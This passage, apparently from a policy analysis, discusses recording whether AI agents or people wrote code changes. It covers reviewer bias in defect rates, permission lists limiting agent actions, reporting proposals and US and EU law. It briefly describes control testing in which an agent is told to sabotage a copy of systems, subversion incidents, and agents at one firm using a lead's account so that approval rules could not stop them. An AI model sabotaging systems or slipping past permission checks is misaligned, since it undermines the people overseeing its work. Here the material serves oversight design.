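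Bias of this kind would distort the defect rates. Suppose 5% of agents' changes and 5% of people's have a fault when they arrive for review. If reviewers find 80% of the faults in changes labelled as agents' work and 50% of those in people's changes, the review records will show faults in 4% of agents' changes and 2.5% of people's. After release, faults will remain in 1% of agents' changes and 2.5% of people's. Either comparison alone would be misleading, because the two groups' changes were equally likely to have a fault when they arrived.

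The answer is to store the authorship label where reviewers can't see it, at least for a sample of changes. This won't always work, because an agent's long commit messages can reveal that it wrote the change.

The strongest alternative to provenance is to control what agents can do. Chan and colleagues propose that companies list the actions AI systems may take, such as modifying live code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, and the level of human approval each one needs. A company can enforce such a list without knowing how much of its finished work agents wrote. It can also test its defences by instructing an agent to sabotage a copy of its systems and counting how many attempts the monitoring catches.

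Both methods have limits. People may grant exceptions so easily, or approve requests so casually, that the list doesn't describe what happens. A test on a copy may be unrealistic, and it measures whether the company could catch sabotage, not how closely anyone checks everyday work. Permissions also work only if the software can recognise an agent. At Bashi AI, agents used the technical lead's account, so a rule that barred agents from approving changes would not have stopped them.

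### Which controls need which records

| Control | What it needs to know about authorship |
|---|---|
| Finding everything a faulty model version wrote | The agent and model version behind every change |
| Stopping people from approving changes they asked an agent to make | Who requested each change |
| Comparing defects in agents' and people's work | Who wrote each change in a random sample |
| Following how far agents have taken over a type of work | The total share |
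| Forecasting defects as agents do more | The total share, and defect rates from a sample |
| Noticing that review is falling behind | Nothing |
| Running automated tests and planting faults to see if reviewers find them | Nothing |
| Limiting what agents may do | Nothing about finished work, but the software must recognise an agent when it acts |

The total is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't change the result by much. Suppose the shop expects agents to produce 1,200 changes next time instead of 600, while people still write 400. At the current rates for agents and people, it should expect 54 defects, compared with 48 if it applied the overall rate of 3% to all 1,600 changes.

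Only part of oversight requires provenance. In Chan and colleagues' terms, an organisation can exercise a good deal of control without it, through permissions, tests and a rule that someone reviews every change. But it needs provenance to understand how well that control works on agents' output compared with people's, and to find what a particular model wrote. A well-kept sample is enough for the comparison, but tracing a model's work requires a record for every item. This is the best argument for the line-level tools, despite their cost.

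### Proposals for reporting to the public and to governments

Most proposals for making companies report on AI's role in their work concern the developers of the most advanced models. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls for these companies to share far more about how they automate their research. This would include how often people review or intervene in AI's work on each type of task, and the ratio of computing power spent on AI-designed experiments to that spent on human-designed ones. To calculate that ratio, a company would need to record whether AI or a person designed each experiment, but the proposal doesn't set out how.

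Fist and colleagues recommend that companies publish this information voluntarily, and they oppose a law requiring it. They want legal duties to cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

OpenAI went further in one respect in September 2026, when it argued that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It didn't specify which measures the law should require or mention authorship records. The choice of measure matters because agents' running time, success rate and share of finished work can move in different directions.

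Chan and colleagues put more weight on confidentiality. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Their leading candidates are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how companies divide their computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. They recommend that companies track defects by level of review, but don't include this measure among the leading candidates for reporting. They consider it moderately to highly sensitive because it could expose weak oversight.

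Industry totals would protect commercial secrets, but they could hide the company that most needs attention. If four companies each report one subversion incident and a fifth reports 16, the average is four. A regulator would need each company's figures even if the public saw only the total. Companies might also understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations help check the results or collect the data themselves.

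### What the law requires

Existing US law requires much less. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use internally. According to Fist and colleagues, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 and not yet enacted, would require confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. An authorship record could help developers meet that deadline, but none of the provisions Fist and colleagues describe requires one.

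Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It doesn't require a record of who or what wrote a finished piece of work. Its closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results.

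The duty also covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It wouldn't normally cover a coding agent repairing a postcode form. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

In the US, minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, under commitments that six companies made to the White House, Reuters reported in December 2026. It is too early to say whether the standards will mention authorship, so a company that built a line-by-line recording system now just to comply with them would be guessing at what they will require.
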